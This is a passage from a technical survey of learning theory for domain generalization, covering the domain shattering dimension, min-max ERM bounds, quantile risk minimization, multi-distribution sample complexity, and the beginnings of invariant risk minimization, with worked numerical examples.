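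Suppose $\tau = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $H$ has five hypotheses, and the family has two hospitals. "Low" then means below 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.10 | 0.15 | low, low |
| $h_2$ | 0.05 | 0.40 | low, high |
| $h_3$ | 0.40 | 0.12 | high, low |
| $h_4$ | 0.35 | 0.50 | high, high |
| $h_5$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | neither, low |

The first four hypotheses produce all four patterns, so the dimension is at least 2. Three hospitals would require eight patterns, and five hypotheses can produce at most five, so the dimension is exactly 2. If $\tau$ rises to 0.45 with the same margin, no hypothesis has high error at hospital A, and the dimension falls to 1.

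The threshold $\tau$ must be the same for every domain. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different threshold for each domain, so it can be large even when the differences in error don't matter. For example, if every hypothesis has between 1% and 10% error on every domain, the errors may still vary around 5% in complicated patterns. But every hypothesis meets a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$, so no training domains are needed to choose one, and $d_{\text{dom}}$ is 0.

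The dimension also depends on how $H$ and the family of domains interact. It can be 0 even when both are complicated, for example if the hypotheses differ only on inputs that no domain produces.

### The upper bound

In practice the learner estimates errors from samples. Suppose that every estimate is within $u$ of the true error, and that some hypothesis has error at most $\tau - \alpha - 2u$ on every domain. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, min-max ERM exceeds $\tau$ on at most a fraction

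$$\gamma = O\left(\frac{d_{\text{dom}} \ln^2 k + \ln(1/\delta)}{k}\right)$$

of new domains.

The proof first shows that $\hat h$ has low error on every training domain. The universally good hypothesis has an estimated error below $\tau - \alpha - u$ on each of them. The worst estimated error of $\hat h$ is no larger than that hypothesis's worst, so the true error of $\hat h$ is below $\tau - \alpha$ on every training domain.

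Next, the proof turns each hypothesis into a partial labelling of the domains. A domain is labelled 0 if the hypothesis has low error there, 1 if it has high error, and left unlabelled if the error is in between. The VC dimension of these partial labellings is $d_{\text{dom}}$. The theorem follows if, with high probability, no labelling assigns 0 to all $k$ training domains but 1 to more than a fraction $\gamma$ of all domains.

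To show this, we draw another $k$ domains from $Q$. If such a hypothesis exists, it probably labels more than $\gamma k/2$ of the new domains as 1. We then pool the $2k$ domains and split them at random into two halves. More than a fraction $\gamma/4$ of the pool has label 1, so the chance that all of those domains land in the second half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^k$. This is the same calculation as in the finite case, with $\gamma/4$ in place of $\gamma$.

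The union bound now only has to cover the patterns on $2k$ domains. Ordinary labellings with VC dimension $d_{\text{dom}}$ would produce about $(2k)^{d_{\text{dom}}}$ of them. For partial labellings, a 2022 lemma by Noga Alon and co-authors shows that at most $(2k)^{O(d_{\text{dom}} \ln 2k)}$ complete patterns are enough to fill in the gaps. The extra logarithm in the exponent is why the bound contains $\ln^2 k$ instead of $\ln k$.

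Min-max ERM uses neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$, so a single trained hypothesis has a range of guarantees for different values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$. Raising $\tau$ and $\alpha$ together can only lower the dimension, so a more lenient threshold gives a smaller bound on $\gamma$.

The later steps of the proof assume only that $\hat h$ has low error on the training domains, which a learner can check. If the worst estimated error plus $u$ is below $\tau - \alpha$, the guarantee applies even if no hypothesis does well on every domain in $Q$. The new domain must still come from the same meta-distribution as the training domains.

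In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues extend the guarantee to hypotheses that fail on some training domains. If a hypothesis exceeds $\tau$ on a fraction $\hat\gamma$ of them, then with high probability it exceeds the slightly larger threshold $\tau + \alpha$ on at most a fraction

$$\hat\gamma + C\left(\sqrt{\hat\gamma\,a} + a\right), \qquad a = \frac{d_{\text{dom}}\ln^2(2k) + \ln(2/\delta)}{k},$$

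of new domains, where $C$ is a constant and $d_{\text{dom}}$ is the dimension at threshold $\tau + \alpha$ with margin $\alpha/2$. When $\hat\gamma = 0$, only the $1/k$ term remains. When $\hat\gamma$ is a fixed positive number, the square root dominates and the rate is $1/\sqrt{k}$ up to logarithms, as in the second column of the table for 1,000 hypotheses.

This bound covers all such hypotheses at once, but each may fail on different domains. If ten hypotheses each fail on 5% of hospitals, up to half of hospitals have at least one hypothesis that fails there. A learner that deploys only one of the ten fails on only 5% of hospitals.

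### The lower bound

A lower bound in terms of $d_{\text{dom}}$ cannot hold for every family of domains. Suppose each hospital's records carry its identification number, and the learner knows every hospital's data distribution but not which hospitals $Q$ will produce. The learner can then use one rule that reads the number and applies the best rule for that hospital, so it needs no training domains, however large $d_{\text{dom}}$ is.

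Dwork and colleagues rule out this strategy by adding a few domains to the family. They start with a domain $D_0$ on which every hypothesis in $H$ is always right, which can be built from a single input that every hypothesis labels the same way. Then, for each domain $D_i$ in a largest shattered set, they add a twin that draws from $D_0$ with probability $1-w$ and otherwise from $D_i$ with the labels flipped. A hypothesis in $H$ with error $e$ on $D_i$ has error $w(1-e)$ on the twin.

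The weight is $w = (\tau-\alpha)/(1-\tau)$, or $2/7$ for $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Any hypothesis in $H$ with more than 30% error on $D_i$ then has less than 20% error on its twin. No rule, inside or outside $H$, has less than 22.2% error on both $D_i$ and its twin. Adding these domains does not change the dimension.

Now let $Q$ produce $D_0$ with probability $1 - 4\gamma$ and otherwise pick one of $d_{\text{dom}}$ slots at random. Coin tosses made in advance decide whether slot $i$ contains $D_i$ or its twin. Because $H$ shatters the original domains, some hypothesis has error below 20% on everything that $Q$ can produce. A learner that has never seen slot $i$ can only guess what it contains, and a wrong guess costs at least 22.2% error. To keep its failure rate down to $\gamma$, it has to see about half of the slots, yet on average only a fraction $4\gamma$ of its training domains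 come from slots at all. The calculation gives

$$k \ge \frac{d_{\text{dom}}}{16\gamma}.$$

For a dimension of 100 and $\gamma = 0.01$, every learner needs at least 625 training domains. A second part of the bound, of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\gamma$, comes from the chance that the sample contains only $D_0$.

The upper and lower bounds therefore agree, up to logarithmic factors, on how domain sample complexity depends on $d_{\text{dom}}$ and $\gamma$. In this example, however, the lower bound applies to thresholds below 22.2% and the upper bound to a threshold of 30%, so they concern slightly different tasks. Dwork and colleagues do not close this gap. They also note that $d_{\text{dom}}$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

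### How large can the dimension be?

If the family contains only one domain, $d_{\text{dom}}$ is at most 1, however rich $H$ is. With more domains, $d_{\text{dom}}$ can exceed the VC dimension $d$. Cut-off rules have $d = 1$, but the error of a cut-off can rise and fall many times as the cut-off moves, if the correct labels alternate along the line. For example, the errors of four cut-offs, in order, could be low, low, high, high on one domain and low, high, low, high on another. The four cut-offs then give all four combinations of low and high error on the two domains. Each additional domain doubles the number of combinations, so three domains require eight cut-offs and four require 16.

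Each doubling also makes the swings in error smaller, because more alternating blocks share the same total probability. In the construction by Dwork and colleagues, the errors on a domain with $N$ blocks are $0.3 \pm 1/(4N)$. Cut-off rules can therefore shatter at least four domains at a margin of 0.01, seven at 0.001 and 17 at one millionth. Combining $d$ copies of this example gives a class of VC dimension $d$ whose domain shattering dimension is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

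It cannot be larger than that, up to a constant:

$$d_{\text{dom}} = O\bigl(d \log(1/\alpha)\bigr)$$

for every family of domains. If $H$ shatters $N$ domains, it contains $2^N$ hypotheses, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ on at least one domain. They must therefore label many inputs differently, and the VC dimension limits how many such hypotheses $H$ can contain.

The last step of the printed proof drops a term of order $\log d$, so the proof gives only $d\log(d/\alpha)$. The theorem is still correct, and a different argument gives the stated bound. Among the $2^N$ hypotheses, we can choose exponentially many, any two of which have patterns that differ on at least an eighth of the domains. Any two of these hypotheses then disagree on more than $\alpha/8$ of the inputs from an equal mixture of the domains. By a standard result, there can be at most about $(c/\alpha)^d$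 hypotheses that far apart, for some constant $c$, and the bound follows.

So any class that is learnable on a single domain is also learnable in this sense across domains, although the number of domains needed in the worst case is large. For the linear classifiers on product reviews, with $d = 1{,}601$ and $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$, $d\ln(1/\alpha)/\gamma$ is about 37,000 product categories, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

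No such result holds without a margin. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) define a similar dimension with a sharp threshold for classifiers that may output several labels, such as "flu or pneumonia". A classifier fails on a domain if, for some label, it misses at least a chosen fraction of the cases. The dimension is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more input features. With one feature, it is at most twice the number of labels, because moving a cut-off in one direction can only increase the share of missed cases for a given label, whereas total error can rise and fall repeatedly.

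Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a finite bound by restricting the domains instead of adding a margin. They assume that the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every domain. The required number of domains then grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Their theorem covers only classifiers that pass on every training domain, so the argument for a single failure would improve this to roughly $1/\gamma$.

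### Similar domains and the 2010 divergence

The dimension is small when the domains fall into a few groups of similar ones. To make this precise, Dwork and colleagues modify the H-divergence:

$$d_{H,\tau}(D, D') = \sup_{h \in H:\ \min\{\varepsilon_D(h),\,\varepsilon_{D'}(h)\} \le \tau} |\varepsilon_D(h) - \varepsilon_{D'}(h)|.$$

The distance between two domains leaves out hypotheses that do badly on both, since a learner would not choose them. If every domain in the family is within $\alpha/2$ of one of $N$ centres, then $d_{\text{dom}} \le N$. To see why, take a hypothesis with error below $\tau - \alpha$ on one domain. Its error is below $\tau - \alpha/2$ at the nearest centre, and so below $\tau$ on every other domain within $\alpha/2$ of that centre. A hypothesis therefore cannot have low error on one domain and high error on another that shares its centre, so a shattered set contains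 at most one domain per centre.

The paper attributes the unmodified version of this divergence to Ben-David and colleagues, but their 2010 H-divergence compares only inputs. The paper's divergence compares errors, so it requires labels and also reflects changes in the labelling rule. The 2010 bound, applied in both directions, connects the two by showing that a hypothesis's errors on two domains differ by at most half the HΔH-divergence plus the domains' joint error λ. If that sum is at most $\alpha/2$ between each domain and its nearest centre, the number of centres bounds the dimension.

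Dwork and colleagues give the example of domains that share a labelling rule and have input densities within a factor of $1/r$ of a common base. A hypothesis's errors on any two of these domains differ by a factor of at most $1/r^2$. With $r = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the modified divergence is at most 0.07, so one centre is enough for any margin of 0.14 or more. A single training domain then suffices, because a hypothesis with low error on it cannot have high error on any other domain in the family.

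### Fixing the fraction instead of the threshold

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, also bound the proportion of new domains on which a classifier does well. Instead of fixing the threshold $\tau$ and bounding $\gamma$, they fix a level $q = 1 - \gamma$ and look for the hypothesis with the lowest threshold:

$$\min_{h \in H}\ \min\bigl\{t : \Pr_{D \sim Q}[\varepsilon_D(h) \le t] \ge q\bigr\}.$$

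At $q = 1$, this minimizes the worst error, ignoring domains of probability zero. At $q = 0.5$, it minimizes the median error. In the example with two hypotheses, the one with 30% error everywhere is better at $q = 0.9$, because the other has a 90% quantile of 50%. The other is better at $q = 0.5$, because its median error is 0.

The learner has only $k$ errors per hypothesis, so Eastwood and colleagues smooth them by replacing each with a small bell curve. The estimated distribution then extends beyond the largest training error, which allows for new domains worse than any in the sample. When $q$ is close to 1, the smoothing favours hypotheses whose errors vary little between domains.

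Their guarantee does not assume that any hypothesis passes everywhere, and it is correspondingly weaker. With unlimited examples per domain, the estimated threshold at level $q$ is valid at level $q - \epsilon$, apart from a correction for smoothing bias, except with probability at most

$$8\,\mathcal{N}\,e^{-k\epsilon^2/64}.$$

$\mathcal{N}$ counts the essentially different risk distributions that $H$ can produce, and the formula assumes that smoothing does not magnify differences between samples. Even with $\mathcal{N} = 1$, 95% confidence requires about 32,500 domains for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Solving for $\epsilon$ shows that it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, though the smoothing bias can slow this to about $k^{-1/3}$ under the weakest of the usual smoothness assumptions.

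The method did well on camera-trap photographs, where each camera is a domain and the task is to identify the animal. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. The table gives quantiles of the average loss per camera, which can exceed 1. Like min-max ERM, GroupDRO is a training method that concentrates on the worst training domain.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
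|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, $q = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, $q = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The $q = 0.9$ version had the lowest 90% quantile and the $q = 0.99$ version the lowest worst-case loss, as intended. But both also had a lower mean loss than ERM, which targets the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras are not random draws from the same population. Either problem would also weaken the evidence about the tail, which depends on a handful of cameras.

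GroupDRO did worse than ERM on every measure in the table. This does not contradict the theorem for min-max ERM, which requires that some hypothesis have acceptable error on every camera and that the number of cameras be large compared with the dimension. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a neural network trained on 243 cameras. When one unusual camera is hard for every hypothesis, min-max training concentrates on that camera and does worse on the others, while a quantile below 1 allows the learner to accept high error on it.

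A second dataset grouped molecules by chemical structure into 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for the quantile method at $q = 0.99$, but its loss on the worst domain was 16.04, compared with 7.16 for the quantile method. The domains contained only 3.6 molecules on average, so the loss on the worst one may reflect a few unusual molecules more than a difference between domains. The 90% quantiles of the loss were much closer, at 0.13 for ERM and 0.11 for the quantile method.

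## How many labelled examples do many domains require?

Min-max ERM requires an estimate of every hypothesis's error on every training domain. For a class of VC dimension $d$, estimating these errors to within $u$ takes about $d/u^2$ labelled examples from each domain, so the total $m$ across $k$ domains grows as $kd/u^2$. For 100 hospitals, a class of VC dimension 1,000 and $u = 0.1$, that is 10 million records, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner can sometimes use far fewer if it can choose where to collect data, or if its classifier is allowed to do badly on a few of the training domains.

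### One predictor for *k* known domains

In multi-distribution learning, the learner can request labelled examples from any of $k$ given domains, and only its error on those same domains counts. It looks for a predictor $\hat h$ whose worst error is close to the best that any hypothesis in $H$ achieves:

$$\max_j \varepsilon_j(\hat h) \le \mathrm{OPT} + \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{OPT} = \min_{h \in H} \max_j \varepsilon_j(h).$$

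The guarantee also covers every mixture of the $k$ domains, but no other new domain.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved that some problems require on the order of $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples. Even a single domain can require $d/\epsilon^2$, and the learner also has to check its predictor on each of the $k$ domains. Sampling every domain equally uses $dk/\epsilon^2$ examples, mostly because some domains get far more than they need.

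*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an example of this waste. In a numerical version, $H$ has VC dimension 3,000, and labels from one domain give no information about labels in another. One of the 100 domains takes about 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each, and the other 89 take 10 each, but the learner does not know which are which. If it has to collect all its examples at once, it needs 1,000 from every domain, or 100,000 in total.

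With three rounds of collection, it can start with 10 examples from each domain, which is enough for 89 of them. It then takes 100 from each of the remaining 11 and finally 1,000 from the one that still needs more, for a total of 3,100. With only two rounds, it has to skip one of these sample sizes. The plan that uses the fewest examples is then to take 100 from every domain and 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000.

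If some hypothesis makes no errors on any domain, a method that Avrim Blum and co-authors introduced in 2017 reduces the number of labelled examples needed to about $(d+k)/\epsilon$. The learner trains a classifier on an equal mixture of the domains until its average error is at most $\epsilon/2$, so at most half of the domains can have an error of $\epsilon$ or more. It then tests the classifier on roughly $1/\epsilon$ examples from each domain, sets aside the domains that pass, and repeats the process on the rest. A hundred domains take at most seven rounds. This gives each domain a classifier, and later versions combine the classifiers into a single predictor using about the same number of examples.

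Each extra round may mean going back to the hospitals for more records. For this error-free case, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a learner with $r$ rounds needs about $d$ times $k$ raised to a power between $1/r$ and $2/r$ labelled examples, ignoring $\epsilon$ and logarithms. The full saving therefore takes about $\log k$ rounds, but three rounds are enough to reduce the factor $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$.

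### When no hypothesis is perfect

The halving argument fails when OPT is above zero, because a hypothesis with average error OPT may have zero error on some domains and error well above OPT on most of the others. Later methods instead treat the problem as a game in which a learner picks a hypothesis and an adversary picks weights for the domains.

In round $t$, the learner chooses a hypothesis $h_t$ with nearly the lowest error on the weighted mixture of domains. The adversary then multiplies each domain's weight by a factor that grows with the error of $h_t$ there, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This update rule is called Hedge. After $T$ rounds, with $T$ of order $\log k/\epsilon^2$,

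$$\max_j \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \varepsilon_j(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \sum_{j=1}^k w_{t,j}\,\varepsilon_j(h_t) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT} + \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is Hedge's guarantee that its weights do almost as well for the adversary as putting all the weight on the worst domain in every round. The second holds because the best hypothesis in $H$ has error at most OPT on every domain, and therefore on every mixture of domains. The final predictor picks one of $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at random each time it classifies an input.

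This shows that a good predictor exists, but drawing $d/\epsilon^2$ new examples in each round would require about $d/\epsilon^4$ in total. For finite classes, Haghtalab and colleagues avoided this by using Hedge for both players. One example from the current mixture gives the learner a noisy estimate of every hypothesis's error. The adversary needs $k$ examples, one from each domain, but can reuse them for $k$ rounds. Each round therefore uses two new examples on average, and the total is of order $(\ln|H| + k\ln k)/\epsilon^2$ at a fixed confidence level.

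Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed the corresponding question for infinite classes as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Two groups solved it independently within months.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) also reuse the learner's examples in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. Their algorithm keeps one growing dataset, in which each domain's share is proportional to the highest weight it has reached so far. The total number of examples is about $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ times the sum of these peak weights. If every domain had nearly all the weight at some point, the sum would be close to $k$ and the saving would disappear.

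The main step in their proof shows that this cannot happen, because Hedge changes its weights slowly. Raising a domain's weight from 1/8 to 1/4 takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, and at most eight domains can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once. There are only about $\log k/\epsilon^2$ rounds in total, so at most about $\log k$ domains ever reach 1/4. A more careful version handles smaller weights and bounds the whole sum by logarithmic factors.

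Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reduced the number of rounds instead. Hedge needs fewer rounds when the errors it compares lie in a narrow range. Peng's method narrows the range by first running a cruder version of itself to find hypotheses with no very large errors. Repeating this reduces the number of examples needed from the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ to $1/\epsilon^3$, then $1/\epsilon^{8/3}$, and so on towards $1/\epsilon^2$. The resulting bound has a slightly larger extra factor than Zhang and colleagues' bound, and the algorithm takes exponential time.

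The table compares these results for $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from every domain | $dk/\epsilon^2$ | 10,000,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\epsilon^4 + k/\epsilon^2$ | 10,010,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022 | $(d+k)/\epsilon^2 + dk/\epsilon$ | 1,110,000 |
| Peng; Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ | 110,000 |

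These figures show how the number of labelled examples scales, but they omit enormous constants. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the same problem would take at least 78 trillion examples.

### Random predictors and noisy labels

The saving also depends on allowing a random predictor. Suppose one diagnostic rule has no errors at hospital A and 40% error at hospital B, and another has the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability for each patient gives 20% error at both hospitals, whereas either rule alone has 40% error at one of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that some problems again require on the order of $dk/\epsilon^2$ examples if the learner has to return a single member of $H$.

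A majority vote over $h_1, \dots, h_T$ removes the randomness, but it may not belong to $H$. The vote's error on any domain is at most twice the average error of the voters, because at least half of them are wrong whenever the vote is wrong. The guarantee therefore weakens from $\mathrm{OPT} + \epsilon$ to $2\,\mathrm{OPT} + 2\epsilon$.

Noisy labels can also make several domains more expensive than the error-free rate suggests. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study the case where one hypothesis is the best possible on every domain, but a limited share of labels is wrong. For a single domain, a constant noise rate leaves the cost at about $d/\epsilon$. For $k$ domains with 25% noise, they prove that the learner needs at least on the order of

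$$\frac{d}{\epsilon} + k \min\left\{\frac{1}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{d}{\epsilon}\right\}.$$

The extra labels are needed to check the classifier on each domain. Telling an error of 1% from zero takes on the order of 100 labels, but telling 26% from 25% takes on the order of 10,000. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the total rises from about 110,000 labels without noise to 1.1 million with it. The alternative is to learn each domain separately, which takes $d/\epsilon$ labels per domain. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the noise rate and may use a different classifier for each domain.

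### Domains chosen by an opponent

A predictor that performs well on all $k$ domains may still fail on a new one. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues let an opponent choose the source domains and the target. No learner can then guarantee low target error, so they set a competitive goal instead.

As with min-max ERM, fix an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$, and assume that some hypothesis in $H$ has error at most $\tau - \alpha$ on every source. It does not have to do well on the target. Let $V$ be the set of survivors, the hypotheses with error at most $\tau$ on every source. The learner has to do nearly as well on any target as the worst survivor does there:

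$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \max_{h \in V} \varepsilon_T(h) + \epsilon.$$

Suppose three diagnostic rules have at most 20% error at every source hospital, and have errors of 5%, 12% and 30% at a rural clinic. With $\tau = 20\%$, all three remain candidates, so the learner may have up to 30% error at the clinic, plus $\epsilon$. If the third rule has more than 20% error at another source hospital, it is ruled out and the limit falls to 12%, plus $\epsilon$. Additional sources can therefore improve the guarantee, but only if they rule out hypotheses that do badly on the target. For target B, the rule "always 0" remains a candidate and is wrong on every target input, so the guarantee is correctly vacuous.

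### Why the strict goal costs *kd*

Any member of $V$ meets this goal automatically. One way to find one is to estimate every hypothesis's error on every source and return a hypothesis whose estimates are all below $\tau - \alpha/2$. Up to logarithms, Dwork and colleagues show that this takes

$$m \approx \frac{\tau}{\alpha^2}\,k\,\bigl(d + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

labelled examples, and that no learner can do better in the worst case. With $\tau = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, this is about 2 million, ignoring $\delta$ and constants.

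The lower bound uses a class in which one hypothesis, $h^*$, has 10% error on every source and the others fall into $k$ equal groups, one for each source. A hypothesis in the group for source $j$ has 25% error on that source and 10% on the rest, so only examples from source $j$ can distinguish it from $h^*$. Each group contains about $2^d/k$ hypotheses, and ruling them all out takes on the order of $d\tau/\alpha^2$ examples from that source. The learner has to do this for all $k$ sources, and choosing sources adaptively doesn't help.

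On the target, $h^*$ is always right and every other member of $H$ is wrong on half of the inputs. Any classifier with less than 25% target error, even one from outside $H$, is closer to $h^*$ than to any other member of $H$, so finding such a classifier is enough to identify $h^*$.

The same class shows why multi-distribution learning can need so many fewer labelled examples. With 100 sources, a predictor that picks a hypothesis at random for each input has about 10.15% error on every source, almost as low as the error of $h^*$. It uses no data, so low error on the sources does not require finding $h^*$. The same predictor is wrong about half the time on the target, where low error does require finding $h^*$.

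The lower rate can be achieved again if $H$ contains the majority vote of any collection of its members and the universal hypothesis has error below $\tau/2$. The learner can then run the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and take a majority vote, which at most doubles the error and is itself a survivor. Cut-off rules satisfy the condition on votes because a majority vote among them is the same as using their median cut-off, but linear classifiers with several inputs generally do not satisfy it.

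### Allowing a few failures

Dwork and colleagues also define a relaxed benchmark, which keeps hypotheses that exceed $\tau$ on up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the sources. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and $1/4$, the cost becomes

$$m \approx \frac{\tau}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma},$$

again up to logarithms. With the same values as before and $\gamma = 0.1$, this is about 200,000 examples, whether there are 100 sources or 10,000. The strict goal would need 2 million and 200 million. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, since the relaxed benchmark has more members and the worst of them may do worse on the target.

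The number of labelled examples no longer depends on the number of sources because the learner only has to reject hypotheses that fail on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of the sources. Such a hypothesis fails on a randomly chosen source with probability greater than $\gamma$. The learner can repeatedly pick a source at random, draw a small batch of about $\tau/\alpha^2$ examples, and record which hypotheses have an error above $\tau - \alpha/2$ on the batch. After roughly $d/\gamma$ batches, it returns the hypothesis that exceeded this threshold on the fewest batches. It uses at most about $d/\gamma$ sources, however many there are.

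Dwork and colleagues show that $d/\gamma$ is necessary by repeating the sources of a small strict problem to make a large relaxed one. For 1,000 sources and $\gamma = 0.1$, they would start with nine sources and include each at least 101 times. A hypothesis that fails on one of the original nine then fails on more than 100 of the 1,000, so the relaxed benchmark excludes it. The remaining hypotheses are exactly those that remain in the nine-source strict problem, which requires on the order of $9d$ labelled examples, or roughly $d/\gamma$.

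The relaxation therefore saves little when $\gamma$ is close to $1/k$. With 100 hospitals and $\gamma = 0.01$, a hypothesis is allowed to fail at one hospital. The same construction then starts with 50 sources, so the lower bound falls only by half.

### Does a small target sample help?

A rural clinic might be able to label a few hundred records of its own. In the worst case, this does not reduce the number of source examples by more than a constant factor. Dwork and colleagues prove that the source requirement remains until the number of labelled target examples $m_T$ reaches the order of

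$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

which is enough to learn from the target alone. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100,000 records. If every survivor is perfect on the target, the threshold falls to order $d/\epsilon$, or about 10,000, but it is still the cost of learning without any source data.

The proof uses a target on which labels are close to coin tosses. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $h^*$ is right on 54% of target inputs and every other hypothesis is right on 50%. A single label gives very little information about which of the roughly $2^d$ candidates is $h^*$.

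This is compatible with the earlier example of the image classifier that relies on background colours, where the source data had left only two main candidates. A small target sample is valuable when the source data have already ruled out most candidates, but it cannot replace the source examples needed to do so.

### Fewer labels, but not fewer domains

The relaxed benchmark also reduces the number of labelled examples needed when the domains are random draws from a meta-distribution. The 2025 analysis of min-max ERM by Dwork and colleagues assumes accurate error estimates on every training domain, which brings the factor $k$ back into the number of examples. The relaxed benchmark avoids this factor because the guarantee in the previous section also covers hypotheses that fail on some training domains. For fixed $\tau$ and $\alpha$, the learner can limit failures to at most a fraction $\zeta$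 of new domains by setting $\gamma$ to a fixed fraction of $\zeta$ and using about $d/\zeta$ examples in total.

The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension $d_{\text{dom}}$. Suppose $d = 1{,}000$, $d_{\text{dom}} = 500$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, with $\tau$ and $\alpha$ as before. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 10,000 domains and 400,000 labelled examples, or 40 per domain. Estimating every error to within 0.05 on every domain, which is one way to carry out min-max ERM, would take 4 billion labelled examples. Dwork and colleagues do not claim that min-max ERM always needs that many.

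Extra labelled examples cannot make up for too few training domains, because the earlier lower bound on the number of domains holds even with unlimited examples from each.

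## How many environments are needed to find invariant features?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a new domain only if it resembles the training domains, and the one that Dwork and colleagues prove for any target can be vacuous. Another approach assumes that some features predict the label in the same way in every domain, while others predict it only by coincidence in particular domains. A classifier that uses only the stable features would work even on domains far outside the range of the training data. Researchers who take this approach call domains "environments" and the unreliable features "spurious".

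*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by using the background, and then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is unreliable, but pooling the photographs hides that difference.

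Ignoring the background may also make a classifier do worse in any new environment where more than half the animals appear against their usual background, as Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*.

### Invariant risk minimization

In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to predict a number $Y$ from one of its causes, $X_1$, and one of its effects, $X_2$. The cause has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

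| Features used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on $X_1$, 0.909 on $X_2$ | 0.048 on $X_1$, 0.952 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM puts most of the weight on $X_2$, because that fits the training data best. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the ERM rule predicts more than 900,000 whatever $Y$ is.

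Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation $g$ on which one classifier $f$ is the best choice in every training environment. If $L_j$ is the average loss in environment $j$, the problem is

$$\min_{g,\,f}\ \sum_{j=1}^k L_j(f \circ g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \in \arg\min_{f'} L_j(f' \circ g)\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Alignment, by contrast, requires the features themselves to have the same distribution in every environment. It would rule out $X_1$ here because the variance of $X_1$ differs between environments.

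The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it requires solving a separate training problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a constant of 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that constant. For a convex loss, the gradient is zero when no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment.

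Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the representation is linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. For $p$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires more than $p - r + p/r$ environments. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, it requires more than 100 environments.

### Counting equations and unknowns

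Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. There are $r$ invariant features $u$ and $s$ spurious features $v$, which in environment $j$ follow Gaussian distributions:

$$u \sim N(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad v \sim N(y\mu_j,\ \sigma_j^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ depend on the environment. The learner is given unlimited examples, each an invertible linear mixture of $u$ and $v$, along with the environment it came from. The goal is to find the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only $u$.

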